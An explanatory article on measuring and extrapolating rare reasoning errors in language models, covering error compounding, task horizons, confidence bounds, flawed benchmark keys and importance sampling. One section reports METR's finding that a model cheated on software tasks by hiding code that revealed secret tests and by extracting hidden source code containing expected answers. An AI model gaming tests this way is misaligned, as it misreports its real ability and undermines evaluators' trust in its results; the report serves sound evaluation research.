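# Rare errors in language model reasoning: measuring them and extrapolating from them

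## What a rare reasoning error is and why small rates matter

A rare reasoning error is a wrong result on a kind of problem that a language model nearly always gets right. Today's models answer almost every question correctly on many standard test sets, but a small share of failures remains. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from school arithmetic. A juggler has 168 balls, half of them are golf balls, and two sevenths of the golf balls are blue. The model gpt-oss-20b, running with low reasoning effort, correctly found that there are 84 golf balls, but then multiplied 84 by 2/7 and got 12 instead of 24.

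Small error rates matter when a model answers many questions or works through many steps. A service that answers a million questions with 99.9% accuracy gives 1,000 wrong answers, while one with 99.999% accuracy gives 10. A 1,000-step job in which each step goes right 99.9% of the time has only about a 37% chance of finishing without an error.

### How a language model produces an answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. After "two plus two is", the token "four" might get 98%, with the rest spread over thousands of alternatives. The software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives sampling as the reason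 the same question can get different answers when asked several times.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likelier tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the likeliest token, so the output "is, or should be, deterministic" (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025), but in practice it still varies. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that in exact repeats at temperature zero, gpt-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs and llama3.1-8b in about 9%. Those figures count differences in wording, and two differently worded answers can both be right. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) instead tracks the quality of answers on reasoning tasks, which also varied between runs under fully deterministic token selection.

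One run of a question is therefore one draw from the model's possible answers, and an evaluator cannot tell from one wrong answer whether the model would fail again. A random failure appears in only some runs of the same input, while a systematic failure recurs when the input is run again. The juggling error is systematic, since Kim and colleagues saw the model fail repeatedly on the fraction 2/7.

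A thinking model is trained to write out intermediate reasoning before its answer. As *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* explains, a language model applies the same fixed function at every token and keeps no separate memory of what it was doing, so whatever it needs later has to be in the text. Writing first helps because the model can record intermediate results and read them back, rather than fit all the work into the very little computation available for an immediate answer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed at even four steps of a simple addition task, whereas its thinking counterpart R1 could carry out more than 100.

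### Steps, tasks and horizons

That addition task is useful for defining terms. Sinha and colleagues gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with an integer, then named words from the list and asked for the running total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the correct totals after "alarm" and then "coach" are 88 and 57.

A step is the smallest unit of work that the evaluator scores as right or wrong, here one lookup and one addition. The per-step error rate is the probability that a given step is wrong, and task accuracy is the probability that the model completes the whole task correctly. A model can get a step right and still fail the task. Suppose it writes a total of 87 at "alarm" and then 56 at "coach". Sinha and colleagues score each step by the change from the previous total, whether or not that total was right, so they count "alarm" as an error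 and "coach" as a success, even though the model has failed the task.

Engineers often state reliability in nines, where three nines means 99.9% correct and five nines means 99.999%. Kim and colleagues call the gap between the two catastrophic for applications where reliability is critical.

The hazard is the probability of failing at the next step, given no failure so far. The term comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. When researchers measure task length in time, they define the hazard over the next minute of task length instead of the next step.

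The horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Researchers measure it in steps for repetitive tasks, and in the time a skilled human would need for varied work such as programming. A horizon means little without its success rate, because the same model has a shorter horizon at 80% than at 50%.

### The independent-step model

The simplest model of a long task treats every step as a separate draw at the same odds. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before it, and that nothing ever repairs an error. Two steps both succeed with probability p × p, three with p × p × p, and n steps with pⁿ. The hazard is then 1 − p at every step. To find the horizon at success rate s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), and so

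n = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha and colleagues prove this as a proposition, rounding the result up to a whole step. When the error rate e = 1 − p is small, ln(p) is close to −e, so the 50% horizon is roughly 0.693/e steps. The table gives the horizons to the nearest step.

| Per-step accuracy | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |
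| 0.99999 | 69,314 | 22,314 | 1,005 |

Each extra nine of per-step reliability (from 99.9% to 99.99%, for example) lets a model complete about ten times as many steps at the same overall success rate. Requiring a high success rate for the whole task greatly reduces that number of steps. A model that is 99.9% reliable per step has an even chance of completing 693 steps, but a user who wants a 99% chance of success can give it only 10.

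Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, points out that the same ratios hold when length is measured in human working time. Under a constant hazard, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth, and each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten. Ord calls the 50% horizon a half-life, as in radioactive decay, because the chance of surviving another stretch of that length is the same however far the run has already come. For example, a system with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

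The formula also gives grounds for optimism, because small gains in per-step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. Raising accuracy from 90% to 99%, a gain of nine percentage points, lengthens the 50% horizon from about 7 steps to 69. Raising it from 99.9% to 99.99%, a gain of less than a tenth of a point, adds more than 6,000 steps. Each halving of the error rate roughly doubles the horizon but raises the accuracy score by less than the one before. Sinha and colleagues conclude that flattening scores on short tests may conceal fast growth in the length of task that models can finish. All of this depends on the independent-step model, however, and the person who made the best-known use of that model drew the opposite conclusion.

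### LeCun's compounding argument

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and for years also at Meta, used the formula to argue that text generators of the current design have no future. Sinha and colleagues cite his slide "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", from a debate at New York University in March 2023. LeCun set out the argument a year later in a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024). If each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

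At plausible-looking error rates, the argument implies that even short outputs will often contain an error. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which rejects the argument, calculates that a 1% error rate would give a 37% chance that 100 tokens are all correct. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) puts the half-life, the length at which the chance of no errors falls to 50%, at about 70 tokens (a short paragraph) for a 1% error rate and 700 for 0.1%.

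*Contra LeCun* quotes a supporter of the argument who uses chess commentary to explain the mechanism behind the algebra. At some point the model writes that the queen was captured when it was not, and every later token then continues from an incorrect board position. Text of that kind is rare in the human writing on which the model trained, so the model has had little training in recovering from the error.

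As Miranda notes, the algebra is valid, but its assumptions about errors are open to dispute. There are three, and each can be tested: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent of one another, and no error is ever corrected.

An evaluator can test whether the error rate is constant by plotting accuracy at each step of a task. Sinha and colleagues did this and found that accuracy per step falls during a run, which makes long tasks harder than the formula predicts. Arbuzov and colleagues expect long sequences of tokens to be correct more often than the formula predicts. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context, and they propose that nearly all the risk of error is in those tokens. If 9 tokens in a 100-token passage each carry a 1% risk and the rest carry none, the whole passage is correct about 91% of the time,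 compared with 37% if every token carried that risk. The hypothesis combines other groups' results, and Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the error rates of both kinds of token together on one benchmark.

LeCun himself called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption" in an interview, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. When he repeated the argument in September 2025, his slide included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Running the same inputs many times would test the assumption by showing whether the failures vary or recur in the same places.

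The earliest objection was to the assumption that errors are never corrected. A commenter under *Contra LeCun* argued that a model that reasons in writing can correct a wrong answer, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. Results from thinking models have since strongly supported this. If every token carried a fixed risk of a permanent error, hundreds of extra reasoning tokens should make answers worse, but they made the answers of DeepSeek's models on the addition task far better.

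Miranda proposes a rival model in which a run moves between two states, on track and off track, with some chance of recovery at each step. If the chance of going off track is 1% per step and the chance of getting back is 5%, the probability of being on track settles at about 83% as the run gets longer. Fitting both models to data on how success varies with run length would show which one describes a given system. The task must also allow recovery, since a language model can recompute a running total but cannot take back an email it has sent.

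LeCun's formula thus fails as a general account of text produced token by token. It is still a reasonable first guess on tasks where one mistake is final, if it counts steps instead of tokens, and Ord recommends it as a baseline for measuring departures.

### Three questions about the tail

"Reliability in the tail" means reliability for the rarest outcomes. The term can refer to three separate quantities, and people easily confuse claims about them.

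A rare error rate can be an average over ordinary questions, such as how often a model fails on problems that are easy for it. Kim and colleagues cite a finding that OpenAI's o1 still failed on about 0.1% of GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, after researchers corrected for errors in the answer key.

At other times the concern is the worst inputs among very many. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that rare but severe failures matter in practice once a model is deployed at scale. LeCun made a related point in the same interview. He said that developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of what people will ask, but that the training prompts are a tiny part of all possible prompts, and somebody will find one outside them that breaks the system. Such inputs barely affect an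 average, so we can learn little about them from it.

The remaining question is whether a model can survive a very large number of steps in a row, which is what a horizon measures.

A good result on one of these does not imply a good result on the others. Suppose two models each fail on one question in a thousand. The first fails at random and could get any question wrong. The second always fails on the same 0.1% of questions and never on the rest. Asking again usually corrects the first model's error but never the second's. On a task of 1,000 steps, the first model finishes correctly about 37% of the time, whatever the steps are. The second always finishes correctly unless the task includes a question it fails on, in which case it never does.

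## Defining a failure and counting failures

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of runs, and the evaluator decides what counts as each. When failures are rare, these decisions can change the rate by a large factor.

### Which inputs, and how many runs of each

A model's failure rate is defined only for a particular mix of inputs. Software engineers use the term "operational profile" for the mix that users actually send. Suppose that a model fails on 0.01% of short sums and on 1% of word problems. A user who sends nine sums for every word problem sees a failure rate of 0.109%, and a user with the opposite mix sees 0.901%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, argue that a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) cannot support a claim about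 reliability, because the mix of questions in the benchmark need not match anyone's use.

Small details of format are part of the input and can affect whether a model fails. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked models to count identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated many times. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the exact count more than half the time for up to 89 letters when they were separated by commas, but only for up to 19 when they were separated by section signs (§).

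The evaluator must also choose between scoring one run of each input and scoring the majority vote of several. A single run shows what a user gets by asking once. Suppose a model gets a question wrong in 10% of runs, always with the same wrong answer. The majority of three independent runs is then wrong 2.8% of the time. If the model gets the question wrong in 90% of runs, voting raises the failure rate slightly, to 97.2%. A stricter score is pass^k, the probability that k separate runs all succeed. For the first question and three runs, it is 73%. The failure rate on that question is therefore 2.8%, 10% or 27%, depending on how the evaluator scores it.

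Answers still vary at temperature zero, so using that setting does not remove the need to choose. When Dai and Fan repeated their counting test five times on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at that setting, the five results at each length agreed about as often as independent draws would.

### Unreadable answers and cheating

Some replies contain no answer. In an earlier version of Dai and Fan's *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, 501 of 9,797 replies had no valid number. Some were blank, and others repeated the prompt or contained stray code formatting. Dai and Fan score such replies as wrong, which makes sense for a user who needs a number. But a 5% share of unreadable replies would hide a true error rate of 0.1%, so it is better to report unreadable replies and wrong answers separately.

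The test, rather than the model, may also cause a failure. In one of their follow-up tests, Dai and Fan limited replies to 128 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its counting in prose, hit the limit in 400 of 460 replies to the standard prompt, and appeared to lose count between 39 and 65 items. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the same model counted to between 320 and 424. Two other models failed because their hosting company's server returned an error message with a code that means success. A test program that checked only that code would have recorded an empty answer from the model.

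Cheating runs are harder to classify, because the output may pass every check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same tooling (METR, 2026). METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the task's secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

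METR's standard method scores the model's cheating runs as failures and estimates its 50% horizon at about 11.3 hours of human working time (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). If METR discards those runs, the estimate rises to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). If it scores them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours, more than 20 times the standard figure.

Each rule has a defect. Scoring a run as a failure because the model cheated can understate what the model can do, since it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Scoring the run as a success credits the model for work it did not do. Discarding the run is neutral only if cheating is unrelated to the difficulty of the task, and in this case it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR calls none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge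 that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so a cheating rate depends on the test set-up as well as the model.

### Errors of different size

A plain failure rate counts every error equally. Sato (2026) reports in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave 127 × 82 as 10,314, when the correct product is 10,414. An error of 1% might be harmless in a rough estimate but serious in a bank transfer. The first version of the counting study allowed an average error of up to 5% of the length, while the second accepts only the exact number.

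Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues similarly distinguish reliability from safety, because frequent failures can be harmless and rare ones disastrous. An evaluator who cares about harm can weight each failure by its cost. Suppose one model makes 100 errors in a million answers, each costing $1, and another makes one error in a million answers, costing $10,000. The second model fails a hundred times less often but does a hundred times as much damage. The weighted figure is harder to estimate than the failure rate, because it may depend almost entirely on one or two severe failures in the test.

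### Wrong answer keys

Errors in the answer key limit how accurately failures can be counted. If a fraction k of the reference answers are wrong, a model that answers those questions correctly is marked wrong. With a true error rate e, the measured rate is close to e + k when both are small. If 0.1% of the reference answers are wrong, a true error rate of 0.01% is measured as about 0.11%. For a better model with a true error rate of 0.001%, the measured rate falls only to about 0.101%. Adding more questions of the same quality does not help, because the number of wrong reference answers grows in proportion.

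Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, tried to lower this floor. They gave questions from fifteen popular benchmarks to several leading models and checked by hand every question where at least one model's answer differed from the key. They corrected the key where it was wrong and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. They call the result a platinum benchmark, meaning one on which a perfect score is possible.

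Vendrow and colleagues removed 26 flawed questions from a sample of 300 in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and corrected the answer key for one more. The average number of errors per model fell from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half of the apparent failures had come from the benchmark. On SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems, the average fell from 18.8 to 4.3. All 24 models they tested, the leading ones of January 2025, still got at least one of the remaining 274 GSM8K questions wrong. Some of the remaining errors were systematic. When asked how many 6-seat buses 4,422 students would need, one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided to get 737, then rounded up to 738 as if there were a remainder. It made this mistake 20% of the time on similar problems whose answer was a prime number.

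The method saves work because nobody has to check questions on which all the models agree with the key. But if the key is wrong and every model makes the same mistake, the question stays in and counts against a later model that gets it right. Human checkers also make mistakes. One hundred of the questions also appear in an earlier hand-checked collection, and the two collections disagreed on one, where Vendrow and colleagues found that an expert had changed a correct key to a wrong one. Removing ambiguous questions also changes what the benchmark measures, since real users often send ambiguous questions.

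Benchmarks of harder tasks have more serious problems. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects, in which automatic tests decide whether the model's code is correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks (about 82, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that rejected working code, so even a perfect programmer could fail them.

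OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human-written fix for some tasks, presumably because the models had seen it in training. This biases the result the other way, because a model can pass by remembering a solution it could not have worked out. An evaluator who sees only the final score cannot separate the two effects. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and pass rates on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since audited that benchmark in a similar way, using software that reads the models' attempts and failure records to flag tasks that are probably flawed.

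FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, needed even more extensive corrections. In June 2026, Epoch AI, the research institute that runs it, released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

Such benchmarks can still rank models whose scores are far apart, but they cannot support a claim about a failure rate of one in a thousand. To measure rates that low, researchers mostly use tasks in which a program generates the question and computes the answer, such as the running-total task used by Sinha and colleagues. Vendrow and colleagues found few or no errors in the benchmarks built this way.

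### How many runs a claim needs

Even with a perfect key, a small number of failures says little about the underlying rate. Suppose that a model passes n independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, since at any higher rate a clean test would be more surprising still. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

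n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on the failure rate after n runs with no failures is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A thousand runs with no failures show only that the rate is probably below 0.3%, and lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 such runs.

The same reasoning works when there are some failures. The upper bound is then the failure rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer. This is called an exact binomial bound because it uses the probability of each count instead of a bell-curve approximation. The approximation is inaccurate for rare errors. With no failures, it gives a margin of error of zero, which would mean the test had proved that the model never fails.

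| Failures seen | 95% upper bound after 1,000 runs | Runs needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 300,000 |
| 1 | 0.47% | 474,000 |
| 2 | 0.63% | 630,000 |
| 5 | 1.05% | 1,051,000 |

These bounds assume that the evaluator fixed the number of runs in advance. An evaluator who keeps testing until 1,000 runs in a row have no failures, and then reports only those runs, has not shown that the failure rate is below 0.3%.

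By the same arithmetic, a perfect score on 274 questions from the platinum benchmarks would show only that the failure rate is below about 1.1%. OpenAI's o1 made two errors on these questions, a rate of 0.7% with a two-sided 95% interval from about 0.09% to 2.6%. The 0.1% that Kim and colleagues cite for the same model on GSM8K lies just inside that range, so the two results are compatible even though one is seven times the other. Comparing two models takes still more data. If one fails once in 10,000 runs and another twice, testing each on 100,000 runs would produce about 10 and 20 failures, and the intervals around those counts (roughly 5 to 18 and 12 to 31) would still overlap. Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed by testing failure-prone inputs more often.

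All of these bounds also assume independent runs, and test runs often come in clusters. Consider a test of 1,000 runs that consists of 100 questions asked ten times each. If the model always gives the same result on the same question, the last nine runs of each question add nothing, and the evaluator really has 100 observations. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

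The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per question and ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs of the same question, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The effective number of runs is the actual number divided by the design effect. With ten runs per question and a correlation of 0.44, the design effect is about 5. A thousand runs without a failure then count as 200 independent runs, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 1.5%. With a correlation of 1, they count as 100 and the bound is 3%.

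A test without failures cannot be used to estimate ρ, the correlation between runs of the same question, because every run gave the same result. The evaluator has to take ρ from an earlier test in which the model failed, or assume the worst case, ρ = 1, and count questions instead of runs. The same problem arises when a program generates thousands of questions from a few templates, because a model that mishandles one template may fail on every question made from it. When the budget is fixed and no failures are expected, it is safer to ask many different questions once each than to ask a few questions many times.

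### Measures of the longest error-free size

An evaluator can report what Sato calls the zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes, instead of a failure rate. The evaluator defines a size for each problem, such as the length of a string or the larger of two numbers to multiply, and tests every problem of size 1, then every problem of size 2, and so on. The horizon is n if the model solves every problem up to size n and gets at least one problem of size n + 1 wrong. The prompt stays fixed, and the definition requires the model to choose the most likely token at every step.

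Sato told GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, to answer without showing any working. It multiplied all pairs of numbers up to 126 correctly and failed at 127 × 82. Its horizon was only 4 when it had to determine whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. It answered that 11000, which contains two ones, has an odd number of them. The third task was to decide whether a string of parentheses is balanced, meaning that every opening parenthesis has a matching closing one. The model's horizon was 10, and it accepted a string of 11 characters as balanced, although no string of odd length can be. Sato adds that the version of GPT-5.2 that reasons before answering also often failed on a string of this kind in OpenAI's web interface in January 2026.

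This method is appealing because it does not sample inputs. The multiplication result covers all 15,876 ordered pairs up to 126, so the evaluator does not need a confidence interval to account for untested pairs in that range. The first failure is also a concrete example that other people can try. A random test could easily miss 11000 among longer strings, and its designer may not think to include strings so short.

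However, a single unlucky problem determines the horizon. If errors fall at random on a fraction e of all products, then the pairs up to n contain about e × n² errors, and the first one will appear when n is near 1/√e. An error rate of 1% therefore gives a horizon of around 10, and 0.01% gives around 100, though both can vary widely by chance. Sato's results for the Qwen2.5 family of open models show the effect. The models with 32 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) both scored 98.6% on products up to 99 × 99, but their horizons were 33 and 42. The 1.5-billion model had a longer horizon than the 3-billion one, 20 against 15, although it was less accurate overall. The horizon also depended on wording, and for the 14-billion model it ranged from 26 to 43 across five ways of asking for a product. Sato accepts that the measure is unstable, but argues that it should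 be sensitive because it is meant as an alarm.

Answers can also vary between runs, so running each problem once can miss a failure that appears in only some runs. Dai and Fan report that the GPT-5 family rejects attempts to set the temperature. If so, a user of GPT-5.2 cannot enforce the fixed choice of tokens that Sato's definition requires. Computing time also limits the method. There are about two billion strings of zeros and ones of up to 30 characters, and each extra character doubles the number. Sato's software makes the search up to about ten times faster, which allows roughly three more characters in the same time.

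Stable Counting Capacity, which Dai and Fan at Stanford University introduced in the first version of their study, is a similar but looser measure. The test starts at a length L of 32 items. The model counts 16 rows of random length between 0.8L and 1.2L, and it passes if its average error is below 5% of L. The test then increases L until the model fails, and narrows the gap between the longest length passed and the shortest failed. A model that miscounted every row of about 100 items by four would pass at that length without a single correct answer. The measure guards well against guessing, but a high value does not mean that the model made no errors.

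The revised study replaced it with a measure based only on exact answers. The model counts the items in one row of each length, starting from a single item. Dai and Fan define the counting capacity as the length that best separates shorter rows, where more than half of the answers are right, from longer rows, where fewer than half are. Across 205 models, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Five repeats of the test around the boundary gave nearly the same value for most models, although a single full test could differ from the others by 20% to 30%.

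Dai and Fan considered using the first wrong answer, as Sato does, but rejected it because the first error is likely to appear earlier when an evaluator tests more lengths. In 284 of their 296 measurements, the model counted correctly at some longer length after its first mistake, which suggests that the mistake was an isolated slip rather than the model's limit. The counting capacity is designed to ignore these slips, but they are what a study of rare errors needs to measure. The capacity is more useful for estimating how long a list a model can usually count, and the zero-error horizon is more useful for warning that a model fails on something small. Neither gives the rate of slips below the limit.

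### How much testing alone can establish

Long before language models existed, researchers on aircraft software found that some failure rates are too low to measure by counting failures. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) examined requirements as strict as one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a program meets this requirement takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies in parallel still takes 340 years. Engineers had hoped to avoid such tests by having separate teams write versions of a program that would vote on the output. Butler and Finelli replied that the reliability calculation for this method assumes the versions fail independently, which nobody can confirm at such low rates without an equally infeasible test.

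In the same year Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior (a statement of how plausible each failure rate seems before the test) and updates it with the results. If every rate from 0 to 1 seems equally plausible at the start, the chance that the next m runs are all clean, after n clean ones, is

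(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 1,000 clean runs, the chance that the next 1,000 will also be clean is only about 50%. To be confident that a program will run for a long time without failing, we need to have tested it without failure for much longer. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that other evidence, such as a careful development process or a mathematical proof about part of the program, can add to confidence, but doubted that it could make up for a test record many orders of magnitude too short.

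Language models are easier to test in one respect, because short questions take little compute and can run in parallel. An evaluator can therefore do the 300,000 runs needed for a bound of 1 in 100,000, though a bound of one in a billion would take three billion runs. Long tasks are much harder to test, since 300,000 runs of an hour each add up to 34 years of running time. The evidence also applies only to the system tested, and the developer may replace the model within months.

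Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply the Bayesian approach to language models in a method called HIP-LLM. They define reliability as the probability that a given number of future tasks all succeed under a stated operational profile, which is closer to what a user needs than an average score. The method divides tasks into domains such as law and coding, and each domain into subdomains such as Python and C++. Results in one subdomain inform the estimates for others in the same domain, and the operational profile determines how much each part counts toward the total. Because people disagree about priors, the method uses a range of them and reports the resulting range of estimates.

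A simplified case with a single kind of task shows how much the prior can matter. After 1,000 clean runs, the even-handed prior above gives a 50% chance that the next 1,000 are clean. The chance rises to 92% under a prior that favours low failure rates as strongly as about 10,000 earlier clean runs would. An evaluator who allows for both priors would report a range of 50% to 92%. Almost all of the difference comes from an assumption, so the optimistic figure is only as good as the reasons for that prior. If the evaluator has such reasons, for example a long record with a nearly identical system, the method provides a principled way to use them.

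HIP-LLM therefore addresses part of the older objection. It estimates the right quantity, accounts for actual use, and shows how far the conclusion depends on prior belief, but it cannot replace the missing runs. Sharing results between subdomains reduces the testing needed only if the subdomains are similar. The method also assumes that every task is an independent draw from the operational profile and starts in a fresh session. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that this assumption fails for agents, whose later results depend on earlier ones through memory and tool use, and that such long runs need a different model.

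## Finding rare failures with fewer runs

It takes far more runs to measure a small failure rate than to show that the rate is small. Suppose that a model fails on 1 question in 100,000, and an evaluator wants to estimate this rate with a standard error of 1 in a million, which is a tenth of the rate itself. After n independent runs, the standard error of a small rate p is about √(p/n). Setting this equal to 0.000001 and solving for n gives

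n = p / (standard error)² = 0.00001 / 0.000001² = 10,000,000

Ten million runs would contain about 100 failures. Reducing the error to 1% of the rate would take about 10,000 failures, and therefore a billion runs. Under the rule of three, 300,000 runs without a failure establish only an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on the rate. If each run is scored by a majority vote of 16 answers, the model has to generate 16 times as many answers.

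Almost all of these runs are on questions that the model answers correctly. Most ways of reducing the number of runs therefore direct a larger share of them to cases where the model is likely to fail.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling tests failure-prone inputs more often than they occur in use, and gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. Let P(z) be the probability of input z in the mix that the evaluator cares about, and Q(z) its probability in the test. Let f(z) be 1 if the model fails on z and 0 if it succeeds. After N tests on inputs z₁ to z_N, drawn at random according to Q, the estimate is

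estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ f(zᵢ) × P(zᵢ) / Q(zᵢ)

If an input comes up 50 times as often in the test as in use, a failure on it counts as one fiftieth of a failure. On average, the smaller weights exactly cancel the extra failures, so the estimate is unbiased for any Q that gives some chance to every input on which the model can fail.

The choice of Q affects how much the estimate varies from one test to the next. The ideal Q would pick only inputs on which the model fails, in proportion to how often they occur in use. Every test would then produce a failure with a weight equal to the true failure rate, so one test would be enough. Constructing this Q requires already knowing every failure, so practical methods approximate it.

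### Why concentration matters

The way failures are spread over the inputs limits how good the approximation can be. Suppose a model fails on 1 input in 10,000 overall, and 1% of inputs cause 90% of the failures. The failure rate is then 0.9% inside this group and about 0.001% outside it. An evaluator who knows which inputs are in the group can test the two parts separately, then average their failure rates with weights of 1% and 99%.

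The most efficient split gives each part a number of tests proportional to its share of the inputs times the standard deviation of a single result. For rare failures, this standard deviation is close to the square root of the failure rate. The saving over ordinary random testing is then about

p / (0.01 × √p₁ + 0.99 × √p₂)²

where p is the overall rate, p₁ the rate inside the group and p₂ the rate outside it.

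| Share of failures caused by 1% of inputs | Rate inside the group | Rate outside the group | Best share of tests for the group | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90% | 0.0010% | 23% | about 6-fold |
| 99% | 0.99% | 0.0001% | 50% | about 25-fold |
| 100% | 1.00% | 0 | 100% | about 100-fold |

The first saving is small because the remaining tenth of the failures is scattered over 99% of the inputs, and the evaluator still needs many ordinary tests to measure them. When the share of failures that is scattered falls from 10% to 1%, the saving grows about fourfold.

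### Learning where a model fails

An evaluator rarely knows the failure-prone group in advance. In their five-nines study, Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, a standard technique for simulating rare events, to find it automatically. They turned nine GSM8K questions into templates, each with blanks and a formula that computes the answer. The juggling template has blanks for the juggler's name, the place, the kind of ball, a number that sets how many balls there are, and two fractions from a list of 31. It can produce about 230,000 different questions. In the ordinary mix P, every value of a blank is equally likely.

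The model answers each question several times, and the question counts as a failure if the majority vote is wrong. The search then works in rounds:

1. Draw a batch of questions from the test distribution Q, which at first is the same as P.
2. Keep the questions on which the model failed. If there are none, leave Q unchanged and draw another batch.
3. Weight each failure by P/Q, so that values which Q already favours do not gain an unfair advantage.
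4. For each blank, calculate what share of the weighted failures each value accounts for.
5. Move Q a tenth of the way towards those shares.

Kim and colleagues ran ten rounds of 500 to 100,000 questions each. If the fraction 2/7 accounts for 80% of a model's failures on the juggling template, its probability of appearing in a test question starts at 1 in 31 (about 3%) and rises to 11% after the first round and about 53% after the tenth.

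Before making the final estimate, they mixed some of the ordinary distribution back in:

final Q = (1 − λ) × learned Q + λ × P

This step, called defensive mixing, guarantees that every question is at least λ times as likely as in ordinary use, so no failure can have a weight above 1/λ. The values tried for λ were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The final estimate uses the importance-sampling formula with a 99% confidence interval, and can include questions from the search.

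The search adjusts each blank separately, so it can miss patterns that depend on a combination of blanks. If a model failed only when the two fractions in the juggling question were equal, every fraction would appear equally often among the failures. The search would not favour any of them, even though the failures followed a simple rule.

### How much the method saved

Failures concentrated on a few inputs. In the examples Kim and colleagues present, a single value of one blank accounted for 81% to 86% of the failures. Numbers and fractions mattered most, while the different names, drinks and places appeared about equally often among the failures.

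The savings varied widely. The table shows three cases with λ = 0.1. The saving is the number of questions ordinary sampling needs for a confidence interval of a given width, divided by the number the method needs for the same width, including the questions used in the search.

| Model and question | Votes | Failure rate | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, length of a fish | 4 | 0.150% | 3.68-fold |
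| | 8 | 0.090% | 6.50-fold |
| | 16 | 0.061% | 16.41-fold |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fruit harvest | 4 | 0.870% | 1.06-fold |
| | 8 | 0.127% | 2.75-fold |
| | 16 | 0.095% | 156.22-fold |
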